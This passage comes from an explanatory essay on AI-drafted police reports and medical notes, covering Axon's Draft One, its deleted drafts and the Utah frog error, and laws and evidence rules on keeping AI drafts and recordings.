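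Departments can also have the software plant absurd sentences in each draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the Summit County Sheriff's Office in Utah tried Draft One for 90 days with six deputies and considered this setting essential, but the extra reading reduced the time saved, and the office dropped the product. On time savings, Daily Press cites a 2024 University of South Carolina study that found Draft One made no difference to how long reports took, and a 2025 follow-up in which officers and supervisors saw improvements in time and quality.

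An officer who deletes the references to squirrels has at least skimmed the draft, but may not have compared it with the recording. Another optional setting requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Deleting or moving text counts as a change, so an officer with a 400-word draft could meet the lowest threshold, 40 words, by cutting two accurate sentences and leaving a false one in place.

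By default, the officer signs a statement that the report accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events" and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. The guide describes two features that reduce the assurance this signature gives. Officers can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks them to sign. New user roles in Axon's system can generate drafts from transcripts but cannot play the recordings unless an administrator changes the setting, so a person in such a role could sign for a narrative without being able to check it against the audio.

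David Ferguson, who heads an association of defence lawyers in Utah, also objects in the Park Record article that an officer who reads the draft may absorb its details into memory and later testify to them sincerely. The signed statement does not protect against this, because by then the report matches the officer's recollection.

### Why the drafts were missing

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from police departments. Its main finding was that Draft One kept no copy of what the model had written. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and the logs showed only that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Nobody could tell which words came from the model, or whether running it again on the same audio would have produced a different account.

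Some departments could not identify which reports the software had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure at the end of each report and could search for the words "Draft One". When a Colorado department struggled to answer a journalist's request, Axon exported the list from its own internal tracking.

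An Axon product manager said publicly that the company did not store drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. In its reply to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon argued instead that Draft One follows long-standing police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for the content. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to the versions an officer goes through when writing in a word processor.

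The comparison is fair for text that the officer wrote, because the officer can explain why an earlier version was different, but not for a model's draft, which the officer did not write and cannot explain. EFF similarly argues that the draft and the edited report are two records from two parties. Storage cost does not justify deletion either, because a 500-word draft takes up about three kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would need less space than an hour of typical video.

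Axon has since changed the product. The 2026 guide describes a setting that keeps the model's original draft. Axon planned to release the setting in December 2025. It is off by default and available only in the United States. The guide also describes a usage report covering all of a department's users, so EFF's complaint that departments could not see who used the software appears to be out of date.

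Officers' edits still disappear, as do the details they type or dictate before the model writes the draft, although the log shows that they supplied some. Axon (2025) describes a separate process in which a language model summarises officers' edits, a second pass removes personal details, and the company keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. These insights may help Axon improve the software, but an investigator could not use them to find out who changed a particular sentence.

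### The officer who became a frog

The best-known error in an AI-written police report is the claim that an officer turned into a frog. None of the main accounts reproduces the report, and they differ on where it came from.

The earliest version of the story is in the Park Record. In late October 2025, Parker Sever, police chief of Heber City, Utah, told his city council about a report his son-in-law, an officer in nearby West Jordan, had mentioned to him. Sever said he had read the report and it was convincing until the officer turned into a frog and a magic book began granting wishes. He thought something "like 'Harry Potter'" had been on in the background.

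In December, a Heber City sergeant gave a different version in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, in which the officer was from Heber City and the film was *The Princess and the Frog*. National coverage, including Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), followed this version.

Sever told the story before his own department had begun its trials of AI report software, so the report he described cannot have come from those trials. Two Utah departments might each have had an AI report describing an officer turning into a frog within a few weeks of each other, but more likely a West Jordan story was wrongly attributed to Heber City. The question remains open because the sergeant spoke as if his own department had learned from the error.

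Neither local account names the software that wrote the report, but OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, attributes the report to Draft One. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. The model may have taken the name from an article that mentioned Draft One as one of the two products Heber City was testing.

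The frog was in the audio, whichever film it came from. The software attributed the film's dialogue to the scene the officer was attending. This is wrong attribution rather than prior override, because a model that relied on its priors about police reports would have left the frog out.

The error was also easy to catch because it was absurd. A crime drama playing in the same room could add a threat or a confession, which would look normal in a police report. An officer might remember that nobody said it, but a supervisor who had only the text would have no reason to question it.

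### Recordings that vendors delete

Police departments usually keep body-camera footage for some time, so an investigator can often check a Draft One report against the audio. Nabla's medical tool erased the audio of each consultation, so if a patient later disputes a drug name in the note, the investigator has only the signed text and what the patient and clinician remember.

There are good reasons to delete the recording of a consultation. It contains the patient's voice, remarks about relatives, and intimate details that do not belong in the note. A data breach would expose all of it, and some patients would speak less freely if they knew the recording would be kept. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it for its purpose. If the recording's only purpose is to help draft the note, that purpose ends when the clinician signs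 the note.

But a clinic could define the recording's purpose to include checking the note, and delete the recording after a fixed period. Ninety days would give most patients time to read the signed note and object. The clinic could allow access only after a complaint or for a random audit, so that few people ever listened. A doctor who doubted an entry a year later would have no recording to check, but deletion would also have removed most of the harm from exposure.

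Keeping the transcript instead of the recording would keep the patient's voice private, but not the details of what was said. The transcript is a poor substitute as evidence because it already contains the speech recogniser's mistakes, such as "cetirizine" for "Cetraben".

Privacy does not explain why Axon discarded drafts, because the department already holds the footage and the final report, which contain nearly all the private information a draft would.

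### California's law on police reports

California was the first state to require police to keep a model's draft. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 524* with what Axon's guide describes.

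| Material | Draft One, May 2026 | California SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Follows the department's schedule for evidence | The audit trail must identify it |
| First model draft | Kept if the department turns the setting on | The agency must keep it as long as the report |
| Officer's additions before drafting | Not kept | No requirement |
| Edits | Not kept | No requirement |
| Software | The log shows that the officer used Draft One | The report must name the program, but not its version |
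| Named person | Signs a statement of recollection | Must verify that the facts are true and correct |

The law's main achievement is preserving the draft. Anyone who has both the draft and the final report can compare them and find the net changes, even without a record of each edit. EFF expects this to let judges, defence lawyers and auditors distinguish the officer's words from the computer's.

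The law defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but a Draft One narrative can include details the officer typed before it was generated. If the draft contains a claim that is not in the audio, the officer may have supplied it or the model may have invented it. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the text that would show which, and the product doesn't keep it.

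The law also protects the draft better than the recording. An agency must keep a trail that identifies the footage for as long as it keeps the report, but this law does not require it to keep the footage that long. If the department's normal schedule deletes the video first, the trail will identify a file that no longer exists. Drafts can also be deleted before the report. Axon offers a setting that deletes a draft when the associated evidence expires, but tells departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than evidence.

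Under the law, a model's draft does not count as the officer's statement, so officers don't have to defend words they rejected. Defence lawyers will also find it harder to present a difference between the draft and the report as a change in the officer's story.

Utah's SB 180 came earlier but requires less. As EFF describes, AI-written reports must carry a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they checked the text. The law does not require police to keep the AI draft for later examination. Disclosure does help a department find the affected reports if a fault comes to light, as Palm Beach County's search showed.

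Prosecutors can impose stricter conditions than legislatures. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI assistance. This avoids the problem of missing drafts, as long as officers disclose their use of the software. According to Daily Press, Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise cases, and she was drafting a policy in October 2026.

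### What US evidence rules require

If courts refused records that nobody could check, organisations would have a strong reason to keep their sources. The US federal rules exclude such records only in some cases. A party that relies on a summary under Rule 1006 has to keep the source, because the other side must have access to it.

Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as evidence that it is true. Under the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), a court can admit a record if someone with knowledge made it or supplied the information, close to the time of the event, as a regular part of the organisation's work. The person in charge of the records can confirm this in a signed certificate. The opposing party can still keep the record out by showing that its source or method of preparation is untrustworthy.

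A scribe's note that a clinician signs on the day of the visit seems to meet the exception's first conditions easily. The opposing party must then show a problem with the note, which is much harder if the clinic has deleted the recording. The exception therefore ensures that someone signs the note, but an organisation may be better off keeping no source. A judge could treat the deletion as a sign that the note is untrustworthy, but the rule does not require this.

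Police reports are treated differently, because prosecutors cannot use the federal exception for public records to introduce an officer's recorded observations against a defendant, so the officer normally has to testify. But prosecutors read the report when they decide on charges, and the officer can reread it before testifying. A false detail can therefore affect the case even if the report never becomes an exhibit. The head of California's public defenders' association said in a State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

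A proposed federal rule on AI output, Rule 707, would close a different gap. An expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable, but a witness who only ran it may not have to. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal in May after mixed public comments. The new draft would require the party offering AI output to show, normally through an expert, that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and to give the other side notice.

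The rule would apply only when the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a judgement that two works of art are similar. A police narrative or a set of minutes mostly recounts what people said and did, which an ordinary witness can describe, so most AI-generated records would probably fall outside the rule. A party relying on the rule might have to produce the input to prove that the method worked, but the draft does not require anyone to keep that input.

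No such rule is close to taking effect. The committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes.

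Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to treat statements by AI as hearsay. In his abstract, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules also contain a developed set of exceptions for deciding which untested statements should be admitted.

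Bellin's approach would cover more AI-generated records than Rule 707, because it does not depend on whether the output resembles expert opinion. A party offering an AI summary would need a hearsay exception, but under the business records exception a certificate might again be enough. Courts would ask about the source more often, but the proposal would not guarantee that anyone had kept it.

### Transcripts, minutes and logs

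US federal law presumes that a certified court transcript is correct, but it also requires the reporter to file the original notes or recordings, which the court must preserve for at least ten years. This arrangement would suit AI transcription equally well. A court policy that only required a person to certify the software's text would leave out the stronger safeguard, which is preserving the source.

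Official minutes rely on approval. In England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 requires the person presiding to sign a council's minutes at the same meeting or the next suitable one, and courts then accept them as evidence without further proof. Approval is a better check than one clinician's signature, because several people who attended can object. But the Act does not require a recording. If the software recorded a suggestion as a decision and the members didn't notice, their approval would give the false decision legal weight.

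The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The organisations that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, so an organisation needs to confirm which date applies to its system.

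The logging duty may not cover most of the software that writes records. The high-risk list includes some police and court uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, but it does not name report writing, minutes or transcription. Even where the duty applies, a log of events could show that a system processed a recording at 10:42, but not what somebody said in it. The duty alone therefore does not ensure that anyone keeps the recording or signs the record.

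### Medical scribes in England and Ontario

In England, health services were using 27 different AI scribes by August 2026, and Stanciuc reports that they had no national oversight. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance that month but had not classified scribes as medical devices, so they did not have to pass its tests of safety and effectiveness before use. In practice, the main safeguard is the clinician who signs the note. Healthwatch warned that errors may stay in the record if the patient does not catch them.

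Before approving products, Ontario relied on vendors' signed assurances about them. These make the vendors answerable for false claims, but they do not preserve any recording or draft from a real consultation.

Classifying AI scribes as medical devices would require evidence about how a product performs in general, which could keep the worst products out of clinics. It would not preserve the recordings either, and a patient who disputes a line in a note would still need the recording of that visit.
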